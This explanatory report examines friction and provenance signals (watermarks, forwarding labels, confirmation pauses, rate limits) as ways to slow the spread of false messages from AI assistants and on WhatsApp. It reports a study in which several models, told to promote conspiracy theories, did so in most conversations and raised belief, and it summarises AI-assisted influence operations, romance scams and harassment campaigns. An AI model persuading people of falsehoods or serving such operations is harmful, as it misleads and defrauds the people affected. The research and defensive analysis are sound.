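# Friction and provenance signals in AI assistant outputs as a way to slow viral spread

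## What are friction and provenance signals, and where would an AI assistant add them?

Friction and provenance signals are two ways to slow the spread of false or harmful messages online. Friction requires a little extra time, effort or attention before an action such as sharing, but still allows the action. An example is a confirmation box that reads "Send to all 40 contacts?" A provenance signal is information attached to a text that lets a reader or a machine learn where the text came from. Messaging apps and social networks have used both for years. AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text on request, have begun to adopt some of them, and people disagree about how much further they should go.

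Text from an assistant often leaves the chat window. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this text moves into document stores, social media streams, search indexes and the training data of later models, while people and software copy, summarise and translate it. By then its origin is hard to verify.

### One false message and its ways out

Suppose a man hears from a neighbour that drinking a glass of garlic water every morning lets people with high blood pressure stop taking their tablets. The claim is false, and a relative who acts on it could have a stroke. But the man believes it and wants to tell his family, so he works with an assistant until he has a friendly, well-organised message of about 150 words. That is about 200 tokens, the units in which a language model writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. An assistant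 may well correct such a claim or refuse to help with it, but a user can also ask only for help with the wording.

The simplest thing he can do next is copy the text and paste it into a family group chat. This transfers only the words, without a link or file, and the AI company does not learn where they went. A signal can therefore survive this step only if it is in the choice of words.

He could instead send a share link, which opens a copy of the conversation on a page that the AI company runs. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone with a link from a personal account can open and forward it, and the owner cannot restrict it to specific readers or set an expiry date. The owner can delete the link, which closes the page to everyone, and readers can report it to the company. Readers who have already continued the conversation in their own accounts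 keep their copies. The company still has far more control over a shared link than over pasted text, because everyone who follows the link visits its page.

Or he could leave the sending to an agent, an assistant that acts through the user's accounts. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes one such product, always-on agents that have their own computers and work across the apps a user connects. The man could tell an agent to email the message to his whole address book or post it under his name. The AI company's software would then do the sending, so the company could count the recipients or delay the message.

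However the text gets out, other people then pass it on. Each share from one person or account to another is a hop, and the chain of shares that grows from the original message is a cascade. When the man's sister forwards the garlic message from the family chat to a friend, she adds a hop to the cascade. The reproduction number is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. A cascade tends to die out when this number is below 1 and to grow when it is above 1. Cascades also slow down by themselves. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011), a study of the news-sharing site Digg, attributes this to later sharers increasingly reaching people who have already seen the story.

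### Marks, counts, caps and pauses

An origin mark is a signal that an AI system produced a text. Recent Claude models add one by watermarking their text, leaving a statistical pattern in their word choices that readers can't see but a detector with the right key can test for. Because the pattern is in the words, it survives copying and pasting, according to Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that Google has put a similar watermark in the text of its Gemini assistant since 2024.

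The garlic message is only 150 words long, which may be too short for such a mark. Anthropic warns that a very short passage may not contain enough text for a reliable signal, but it doesn't say how short. If the man had written the draft himself and asked only for corrections to grammar and punctuation, the mark could appear only in those few corrections, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). His relatives wouldn't see the mark in either case. In *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, Germani and Spitale (2026) distinguish the invisible watermark, which software reads, from the visible "AI-generated" label, which is for people. A platform may or may not base that label on a watermark.

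Propagation metadata records how a text has spread. WhatsApp keeps this record for forwarded messages. According to its *How to prevent the spread of misinformation*, the app shows a double arrow and the words "Forwarded many times" once a message has gone through a chain of five or more chats. These messages also have tighter limits on further forwarding. However, the record starts only when someone first uses the forward button. When the man pastes the assistant's text into the family chat, his relatives see an unlabelled message, as if he had written it himself.

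An assistant cannot easily supply the missing count, since it writes the text before anyone shares it. Some experimental watermarks can hold extra data, such as a timestamp or a user identifier. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) describes this as useful to platforms that investigate misuse, but also as a privacy risk, because users may be unable to inspect what their text carries. But the model embeds the data as it writes, so they are the same in every copy and cannot show how many times the text has been shared.

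A rate limit caps how much an account may generate, send or post in a given time, for example 50 emails an hour. Unlike friction, which leaves an action possible, a rate limit blocks it once the account reaches the cap. It restricts high-volume use without affecting someone who sends one message to a family chat. *When Agents Talk*, by the security firm 10a Labs (2026), examined 228,684 posts collected over seventeen days from more than 39,500 accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post. It documented coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. A cap per account would slow such a campaign, at least until its operators spread the work over more accounts.

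ChatGPT already adds friction before sharing when it acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, message, comment or invitation among the actions that may need extra review, in which case the user may see a card that describes the action, with buttons to deny or allow it. The Apple news site iClarified (2026) reported in October that when ChatGPT sends through the Messages app on a Mac, the user by default approves the text and the recipients, but can choose "Always allow" for a given chat, which removes the pause there.

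This friction therefore lasts only as long as the user wants it. For misinformation, *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) favours friction that is overt, protective, and in place whether or not the user has opted in. ChatGPT's card also has a different purpose, because it protects the account holder from an agent's mistake and does not address whether garlic water works.

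A pause may stop some people from sharing even when they remain free to carry on. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested three kinds of prompt, showing one to each person who had just chosen to share an item of disinformation. Depending on the prompt, 66% to 78% still chose to share it, so roughly a fifth to a third changed their minds. The experiment measured stated intentions, not actual sharing. It also compared each person's answer with their own earlier one, so some of the drop may come simply from asking people twice.

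### Who wrote it, how far it went, and whether it is true

A relative who receives the garlic message might wonder whether an AI wrote it, how far it has spread and whether it is true, and could easily confuse these questions. An origin mark helps answer only the first and propagation metadata only the second, so neither helps establish whether the message is true.

Neither a watermark nor a forward label shows whether a message is true. If the man's neighbour had typed the claim by hand, it would be just as false but carry no watermark. If the man had asked the same assistant for a correct account of what blood-pressure tablets do, that text would carry the same watermark as the false one. An accurate flood warning from a local council may go through five chats in an afternoon and pick up the label "Forwarded many times". WhatsApp tells users that wide sharing does not make a message true.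 The forward label also doesn't show who wrote a message, and the watermark doesn't show how many people have seen it.

Germani and Spitale think that confusing provenance with reliability does harm in both directions. If people learn to read "AI-generated" as "unreliable", they will distrust accurate text, including public health material that assistants can help to write clearly. If they learn to treat unlabelled text as safe, they will be less wary of falsehoods written by people or by models that leave no mark. Some object that the public wants to know when somebody has used AI. Germani and Spitale reply that people mostly want to know other things, such as whether a quotation is real or whether an expert checked the claim. Their argument is conceptual, and it would take experiments to show whether readers do become less careful with unlabelled text. The distinction between provenance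 and reliability doesn't depend on those experiments, because a watermark shows only that a model chose the words, which may be true or false.

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) divides the question of authorship into three tasks: judging whether a text resembles machine writing, working out how it was actually produced, and vouching that a named person wrote it in a given setting. Each task needs its own evidence. The weakest evidence comes from detectors that have no mark to look for and judge by style alone. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven such detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI text. That figure fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, even though AI had now helped write them.

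Those detectors are old, but part of the difficulty is permanent, because a person and a model can write the same words, and the text alone then cannot show which of them wrote it. Schnell shows that if human and AI texts are equally common, the lowest error rate any detector can reach is half the overlap between the two distributions of text. A watermark makes detection easier by adding a pattern that human writing would contain only by chance. However, Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the text.

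### Who controls which step

An AI company controls how its model generates text and how that text leaves its own product. It can steer the model's choice of words and leave a watermark in them. It can also ask the user to confirm before an agent sends something, limit how much the agent sends, or take down a share link. Once a user pastes a message elsewhere, the company can influence what happens to it only through whatever it has already put into the words.

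The platform where people share content, such as WhatsApp or X, controls every later step in its spread. WhatsApp can count forwards and restrict them. A social network can remove a false post, rank it lower in feeds and search results, or attach a warning. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) examines how these three options affect health misinformation. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 18 platforms with rules on disclosing or labelling AI content, 13 of which describe their own techniques for identifying it. Six, including Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, emphasize realistic media that could mislead viewers, and a few paragraphs about garlic don't really fit that description.

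Friction and provenance signals are hard to combine because AI companies and platforms each lack information the other holds. A platform needs a detector to act on an origin mark, and the AI company holds the key. As of December 2026, Anthropic offers detection of its text watermark only in a private preview, to eligible organisations such as regulators, media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some enterprises that have to check their own Claude output. Its key detects only Claude's mark. The AI company, in turn, can't see the platform's forwarding counts. Some firms are both AI company and platform, such as Meta, which builds AI models and owns WhatsApp. But Meta has no say over how OpenAI marks text that someone copies from ChatGPT into a WhatsApp chat.

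### Carrying evidence from platforms to assistants

Most of what researchers know about how people respond to labels, limits and pauses comes from platforms, and findings from one platform may not apply even to another. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* that much of the literature covers single platforms, which makes it hard to tell human habits from the effects of one site's design. Field experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause, but they usually depend on the platform's cooperation, and few outsiders can repeat them. Surveys and laboratory studies are easier to run but reflect less closely what people do on a real feed.

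*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a YouTube experiment, in which short videos taught viewers to spot manipulation techniques, to estimate what the same lesson would do on Twitter. The paper is unusually explicit about its assumptions, which are reasonable but could each be wrong. It assumes that the effect carries over between the two sites and lasts a full month, that sharing falls in proportion to susceptibility, and that people keep seeing as many posts as before.

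Friction may work differently in an assistant than on a platform. WhatsApp's forwarding limit affects people who have just received a message and put no work into it. Someone using an assistant has often asked for the text, revised it and decided to send it, so a pause may be less likely to change their mind. But someone who is still editing may also be more open to correction than someone about to forward a message, and platform data cannot settle which is right. A pause on copying would also delay the many people who want a cover letter or a recipe for themselves, whereas everyone who forwards a message is passing something on.

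## Does text written by AI spread further or do more harm than other text?

If AI-written text spreads no further than human text and misleads no more people, the garlic-water message needs no friction that the same message typed by a neighbour wouldn't also need. Researchers have good evidence about AI-made images and video on one platform, and about what happens when a person talks to a model. They have very little evidence about AI text that passes from one person to the next.

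### Images and video on X

The clearest measurements of spread come from X, where Community Notes lets users write corrections to misleading posts. For *The Synthetic Media Shift* (April 2026), Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos collected more than 150,000 pairs of a note and the post it criticised. Their study covers images and video, not text. They sorted the posts into genuine pictures with a misleading caption, edited pictures, and AI-generated ones.

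A post counted as viral if its total reposts, likes and replies were in the top 1% for that month among posts of the same medium. A category's "virality share" is its share of the viral posts divided by its share of all the posts, so a value of 1 means that the category goes viral as often as its numbers would predict. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, compared with 1.02 for edited images and 1.13 for edited videos, and 0.91 for miscaptioned images and 0.97 for miscaptioned videos. With a virality share of 1.56, AI images that made up 16% of the misleading image posts in a month would make up about 25% of the viral ones.

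The top 1% is a small group, perhaps twenty image posts in an average month, so the monthly values vary widely, though AI content stayed above 1 in most months. The comparison also covers only misleading posts. Likes contributed more to the AI posts' success than reposts or replies did. A like may lead X to show a post to more people, but it isn't a hop, and a pause before sharing wouldn't affect it.

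In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading between January 2023 and January 2025, of which 7.3% contained AI-generated material. After they adjusted for topic, media type, follower count and other differences, the AI posts received about 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than the other misleading posts, even though they were less believable on the whole.

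The dataset includes text, but only 12.6% of the AI posts, about 760, had no image or video attached, and some of those linked to one. The researchers also identified AI content from the wording of the notes. Someone correcting a fake photograph will usually mention that it is fake, but someone correcting a false paragraph has little reason to ask whether a model wrote it, and no reliable way to find out. Much AI-written text is therefore probably in the comparison group, so the 16% is best read as a finding about pictures.

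### How much AI text people see

There is a lot of AI-written text on the web. Dolezal and colleagues used Internet Archive data to estimate that AI wrote 35% of new material. Pew Research Center (2026) made its own estimate in August and describes its findings for pages published since ChatGPT's release as broadly in line with theirs. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date, so its estimate for recent pages covers only dated pages, not the web as a whole.

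A page that nobody opens does no harm, so what appears in people's feeds is a better guide. Pangram Labs, which makes AI-detection software, has a browser extension that scans posts as its users scroll. PPC Land reports that the company used it to gather 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from users of LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit who had agreed to share their data. The detector classed 13.8% of all the items as AI-written, according to the company's own summary, *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that the figure was about one in four for posts over 250 words, and 41% on LinkedIn, while 98% of Reddit replies were classed as human-written.

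People who install an AI detector aren't typical readers, and the detector relies on style, with the risk of error that Schnell describes. These figures show that people see a lot of AI text, but not how much of it is false, because Pangram didn't measure whether the posts were true. Some posts, such as a LinkedIn essay on leadership, may waste a reader's time without misleading anyone.

### Whether AI-written falsehoods persuade

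AI has mostly matched human writers in experiments where people judge texts. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which readers distinguished AI text from human text at rates close to chance, and one by Kreps and colleagues in which readers found AI-generated political messages as credible as those by journalists. Park and Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and misinformation*, reviewed 24 studies and concluded that language models can write highly convincing misinformation.

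The newer results on conversation are more striking. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by an average of 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards made little difference.

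When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the effect shrank and belief rose by only 4.6 points, while the model remained about as good at talking people out of a theory. In about 15% of the conversations it didn't argue for the conspiracy, and in many of those it ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. The remaining persuasion came largely from true statements arranged misleadingly, which would pass a claim-by-claim fact-check.

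The last experiment included four of the most advanced models at the time. When researchers asked the models to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 tried to do so in only about a fifth of conversations. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried in 88% to 97% of theirs, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. How far an assistant will help with a falsehood therefore depends partly on choices its developer makes.

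In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for the theory, that proportion rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, though neither rise was quite statistically significant. It didn't clearly change with Gemini, and it fell with GPT-5.2. So when the model argued for the theory, people came to believe it more without becoming much more willing to share it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims that could damage their reputation. This is encouraging, but these were mock posts for a public feed, and someone worried who is writing to family may feel they have less reputation at stake.

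The experiments have two other limits. The participants had signed up to sit through the conversation, which almost nobody does with a stranger's post. And because no humans did any persuading, the experiments don't show that a model persuades better than a person. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments that bear on that comparison. The benefit of arguing for the truth was clearest for human persuaders, who did worst when they had to argue for a claim they believed to be false. A model may not have that disadvantage. Its typical message is also about four times as long as a person's.

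### Supply, demand and the cost of reaching people

Before most of this evidence existed, *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown because demand, rather than supply, limits how much false content people consume. Falsehoods were already easy to make and find, and most went unnoticed. The average internet user sees few. People who consume many tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they seek them out. Extra supply would matter only if those people couldn't already find enough, and there is no sign of that. AI also doesn't increase the time people have to consume content.

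They make a similar case about quality and personalisation. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods. AI can help those outlets too, and reliable content is so much more common that misleading content would have to gain 20 to 100 times more from AI to outweigh the benefit to reliable content. Tailoring a message doesn't reduce the cost of reaching its reader, which was always the main obstacle. They rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and accept that the effect might be larger elsewhere. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the outsized effects many had predicted did not happen.

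The usual reply is about cost. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, write that the cost of producing persuasive falsehoods has collapsed, while the cost of checking them remains high. They use this to motivate a detection tool and don't measure spread. The reply is stronger if AI can deliver text as well as write it, because one operator could then run hundreds of accounts that answer people individually. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered chatbots that befriend people at scale and then mislead them, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative".

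Threat reports from AI companies allow a rough test, since they describe people who tried to gain influence with AI-generated text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has the clearest case. A user connected to the Russian network Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers received 57. Because the same model wrote the tweets at the same time, the accounts' existing audiences most likely explain the gap.

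High volume did not bring wide reach in these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) traces one operation to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake commenting accounts. The operation published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and found no evidence that it had reached anyone outside them. Another operation, aimed at Malaysia, ran about a thousand fake accounts and got the same rating. OpenAI gave the lowest rating, Category One, to a China-linked campaign that had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data.

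The operations that did reach people used outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach when state media distributed the content. In one case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station. Two campaigns that OpenAI describes had almost no success on social media, but regional news sites in Argentina and several African countries published their articles. One set appeared under the name of an academic who seems not to exist. This is a weakness in the demand argument, because fluent AI text can meet a small newsroom's need for copy even if no reader was looking for a falsehood.

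These reports are biased because AI companies can describe only the operations they catch, so a campaign that reached millions undetected would be missing. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic stopped some operations before they had time to build an audience. The demand argument still holds up well for ordinary posts, where six identical starts led to very different outcomes.

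It holds up much less well for conversation. Using AI to keep targets talking was speculation in 2023, but it is now a working business, at least in fraud. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. Those who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human operators using ChatGPT, with some automated help, then took over on Telegram and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' own records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this. They still had to pay for advertising to find their victims, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would have predicted. But once a man had replied, AI made it easy to keep him talking, and Costello and colleagues' results suggest how persuasive a conversation can be.

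### A few people do most of the sharing

Both demand for false news and the sharing of it are very uneven. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people (0.3%) posted 80% of the panel's political tweets linking to "fake news" sites, meaning sites that pose as news outlets but lack their editorial checks.

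At most 7.1% of these supersharers could have been bots, and the group's posting times looked like everyone else's. Their average age was 58, and 59% were women. Three quarters of their posts were retweets, which they seem to have made persistently and by hand. On an average day, each shared about 16 links to political news, 2.8 of them to fake news sites.

DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, also traced a large part of Twitter's low-credibility content to a small number of accounts. Twitter had disabled many of these accounts by the time of the study, but has since reversed that clean-up under new ownership. AI-generated material may be less concentrated in a few accounts. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, accounts that posted misleading AI content averaged 1.44 such posts each, against 2.43 for other misleading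 content, and had fewer followers. These figures describe who first posted the material, not who shared it.

Because a small group shares most fake news links, measures that work only on ordinary users have a limited effect. If a reminder persuaded everyone in that panel except the supersharers to stop linking to fake news, it would remove only 20% of the links, even though it had reached 99.7% of the people. A reminder is probably less likely to persuade someone who retweets such links daily out of conviction than someone who does so once a month by mistake. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues therefore favour measures that target supersharers or limit retweets, which would inconvenience few others.

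However, the 80% figure makes the supersharers look more dominant than they were, because it counts what people sent, not what others received. About 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied only about a quarter of the fake news in those followers' feeds. The rest came from other accounts, which a measure aimed at everyone could still affect. The study also counts only links to known sites, so it would not include a message like the garlic one, which has no link and travels through family chats.

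The supersharers of 2020 spread falsehoods mainly by retweeting, which doesn't require an AI assistant, so a pause or a cap inside ChatGPT would miss most of what they did. It would have more effect on people who compose something new and on agents that post for their owners.

### Harms that need many hops and harms that need one

The garlic message does most of its harm by being passed on. The man's family chat may have eight people in it, and the claim becomes a public health problem only if enough of them share it. Rumours about kidnappers, poisoned water or a coming bank closure work the same way. A small reduction in sharing at each hop therefore compounds. When the reproduction number R is below 1, one original message leads to 1/(1 − R) sharers on average, counting the first. With R at 0.9, that is 10 sharers. If friction stopped one in five would-be sharers at every hop, R would fall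 to 0.72 and the total to between 3 and 4.

Broadcasting falls in between. A false story on a radio station reaches thousands of listeners at once. Friction between listeners cannot undo that, but it can slow the story's further spread.

Fraud doesn't depend on people passing messages on. The Indonesian men lost money to messages written for them alone, which a scammer would rather they showed to nobody. A second scam in OpenAI's report offered to recover money that people had lost to other fraudsters, using fake law firms and a copy of an FBI website. Holding back one in five of these messages would spare at most one victim in five, because the effect doesn't compound as it does with resharing. Forwarding a scam message to a sceptical relative may be the best thing a victim can do, and friction would make that harder.

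Targeted harassment is similar, because a message can do harm with only one reader. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described a campaign against dissidents that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The campaign's methods included filing false complaints to get critics' social media accounts closed and impersonating US officials to frighten them. Anthropic found an operator who had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. None of those messages had to be forwarded to work, so a forward label would never have appeared on them. Anyone trying to intervene would have had to do so earlier, when the operator asked a model for the words or when an account began sending them.

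## How much did WhatsApp's forwarding limits slow the spread of messages?

In the spring and summer of 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread through WhatsApp groups in India, and mobs attacked strangers they took for the culprits. Poynter (2018), a journalism institute, reported in July that misinformation on the app had contributed to roughly a dozen deaths since May, and that the Indian government was threatening to sue. Until then, a user could forward a message to up to 256 chats at once, according to MIT Technology Review.

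The company cut that number in steps. In July 2018 it began a test that lowered the limit to 20 chats worldwide and to five in India, where people forward more than in any other country, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). In India it also removed the shortcut button for forwarding photos and videos. In January 2019, after six months, it lowered the limit to five chats for everyone. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, it added a stricter rule for messages that had already gone through five or more hops, which a user could now forward to only one chat at a time. Since May 2022, any message that somebody has already forwarded can go to only one group at a time. As of December 2026 the rules are:

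| Hops the message has made | Chats a user can forward it to at once |
| --- | --- |
| None | Five, including groups |
| One to four | Five, of which only one can be a group |
| Five or more | One |

The limits add friction to forwarding but don't prevent it, because a user who reaches the limit can open the message again and forward it to more chats. Reaching 30 friends takes six rounds of forwarding under the five-chat limit and 30 under the one-chat limit.

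The limits restrict how many chats a message can be forwarded to, not how many people it can reach, and the maximum group size has grown. In 2019 a group could have 256 members, so five forwards to full groups reached at most 1,280 people. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026) reports that in November the company began raising the maximum from 1,024 to 1,500. One forward to a full group of 1,500 reaches more people than five did in 2019, though most groups are much smaller.

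### How the app counts hops without reading messages

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the phones of the sender and recipients read a message, not the company's servers. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that the app puts a hidden counter inside each message and raises it by one whenever someone forwards the message. The counter doesn't record who wrote or forwarded the message. According to NDTV, WhatsApp encrypts the count too. The recipient's phone has to decrypt the message to display it, so the app can read the counter there, show the forwarding label and apply the limit.

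Each copy has its own counter, which measures the length of the chain behind that copy, not the total number of copies. If the man's sister forwards the garlic message to five friends, every one of those copies has a count of one. If one person in each chat then forwards it to five new chats, and the pattern repeats, the message will appear in 5 chats, then 25, 125 and 625, or 780 in all, before any copy reaches a count of five. Real chains rarely branch so evenly, but a message can still spread widely before the strictest rule applies. By contrast, a message passed along one person at a time gets the label "Forwarded many times" after only five people have forwarded it.

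Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, in *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp*, analysed about five million messages from 5,953 groups, which 3,500 people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh agreed to share. The messages date from late 2023 to mid-2024, when all the current limits applied. About 24% had a forwarding count of at least one, and only 1.5% had a count of five or more.

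### What a small cut at each hop does to the total

The reproduction number R, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces, helps explain why a modest limit might have a large effect. One original sharer leads to an average of R sharers at the first hop, R² at the second, and so on. The expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1.

Suppose each sharer in a cascade leads to 0.9 new sharers on average (R = 0.9). If a limit removes 10% of the new sharers at each hop, R falls to 0.81 and the average total falls by nearly half, from 10 sharers to 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

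When R is above 1, the cascade keeps growing until it runs out of people. If R is 1.2, a 10% cut lowers it to 1.08, so the cascade still grows. A 20% cut lowers it to 0.96, and the cascade ends after about 25 sharers on average. In general, a cut stops a growing cascade only if it is larger than 1 − 1/R, which is about 17% when R is 1.2 and 50% when R is 2.

A cut too small to stop a cascade still delays it. When R is 1.2, a message needs about 28 hops to reach its first thousand sharers, and when R is 1.08, it needs about 56. If each hop takes the same time, fact-checkers have twice as long to respond. The formula simplifies a good deal because it treats R as constant, while real cascades slow down as they reach people who have already seen the message.

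A forwarding limit lowers R only by restricting people who would otherwise exceed it. If nine people forward a message to one chat each and a tenth forwards it to 31, a limit of five reduces the total from 40 chats to 14, provided the tenth person stops after one round. If all ten had sent it to four chats each, the limit would change nothing. The limit therefore restricts heavy forwarders, much as Baribi-Bartov and colleagues recommended for retweets. It also applies at every hop, so its effect compounds, whereas a pause inside an AI assistant would apply only once, before the first hop.

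### What WhatsApp measured

WhatsApp reported in 2020 that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after it introduced the five-chat limit. It also reported that the number of "highly forwarded" messages fell by 70% after the one-chat rule of April 2020. The Jakarta Post (2020) published the 70% figure on 29 April, only three weeks after WhatsApp announced the rule.

Neither figure comes with a control group of similar users who kept the old limit over the same weeks. The 2018 test might have provided a rough one, because the limit was five in India and 20 in other countries, but WhatsApp published only its conclusion that forwarding had dropped significantly. The lack of a comparison matters most for the 2020 figure. WhatsApp introduced the one-chat rule because forwarding had surged in the previous weeks, and surges tend to fade by themselves. Still, a fading surge alone probably can't explain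 a 70% drop in three weeks while the pandemic dominated the news.

The 70% drop also doesn't show that people reconsidered what they were sending. The company counted messages sent, so someone who now forwards a chain message to one chat instead of three or four produces a drop of about that size without any change of mind. This hardly matters for slowing a cascade, since fewer copies mean fewer new readers, but it does matter if the goal is to make people more careful.

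The percentages also cannot go into the formula as cuts in R, because they describe totals, which already include any compounding. If every forward belonged to a cascade with R at 0.9, a 4% cut at each hop would reduce the total by a quarter. The limits may therefore have changed individual behaviour less than the figures suggest.

The largest gap in these figures is that they don't show how many of the prevented forwards were false, which WhatsApp can't know because it can't read messages. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked the company in 2024 how it judged which measures worked. According to Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, the company answered with the two percentages and the number of accounts it bans, and added that its limits also hold back many harmless messages.

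A professional fact-checker reviewed 2,019 items in Liu and colleagues' data, all from the last months of 2023 and with a forwarding count of five or more. About 57% were ordinary content such as greetings, advertisements, entertainment, religious messages and news. Another 20% were misinformation, and hate speech and political propaganda each made up 5% to 6%. In this sample, the one-chat rule applied to ordinary messages nearly three times as often as to misinformation. The sample comes from one Indian state and from groups that people were willing to share with researchers, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

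### Ways around the limits

WhatsApp's figures cover only forwarded messages, so they miss whatever people pass on by other means. Fact-checkers in Brazil had already noticed in 2018 that people were saving images and videos to their phones and sending them as new messages, Poynter reported. This removes the forward label and resets the count. Text is even easier to pass on this way, because pasted text carries no count. Govindraj Ethiraj, founder of the Indian fact-checking project Boom Live, thought making forwarding more cumbersome was a step in the right direction, but expected people to find workarounds whenever they had a reason to.

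Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Break the Chain*, looked for workarounds to WhatsApp's forwarding limits in about ten million messages from 1,101 public political discussion groups in Brazil. Of the content that had the label "Forwarded many times" on some copies, 59% also circulated without it. Some of the unlabelled copies may have been nearer the start of their chains, where the count was still low. But the researchers concluded that people can easily and deliberately share media beyond the limits.

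A campaign worker with 40 groups to reach will very likely save and resend a message to get around the limit, while someone forwarding a health tip to a few relatives probably won't. The friction is therefore weakest against the people who work hardest to spread a message. WhatsApp deals with some of them separately by looking for unusual account behaviour, and it told Mozilla that it bans more than eight million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging.

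### A simulation of public groups

Some of the same Brazilian researchers had tested the five-chat limit in 2019, in a simulation based on real data. For *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, Melo, Vieira and colleagues joined public political groups through invitation links and collected the images that members posted around elections in three countries, from 414 groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia. They chose images because people usually pass them on unaltered, which makes copies easy to match.

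They then drew a network linking any two groups that shared a member. In India, 93% of the groups formed a single connected network, and the average distance between two groups was about three links. Some Indian users belonged to more than 300 groups.

The researchers ran a model that epidemiologists use for infections on this network. Each user either hasn't received the message, has received it without sharing it, or has shared it. The simulation begins with one random sharer, who posts the message to some of their groups, up to the forwarding limit. Everyone in those groups receives it, and each of them may then become a sharer, with a probability of 0.1 in the main runs. The researchers ran the simulation with limits of 5, 20 and 256.

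Lower forwarding limits slowed the message, most of all in India's large network. The paper is inconsistent about how much, giving a tenfold reduction in speed in one passage and a delay of up to a hundredfold, compared with the limit of 256, in the conclusion. The final reach hardly changed. In the main runs, the message reached the entire network within about 60 rounds whatever the limit.

Very contagious messages got through because a limit applies to each person, and a group contains many people. If one member of a 100-person group forwards a message under the strictest possible limit of one chat each, it reaches one other group, and the cascade barely keeps going. If 20 members forward it, it can reach 20 other groups. Melo and colleagues worried that professional teams would write alarming falsehoods that many people would want to forward.

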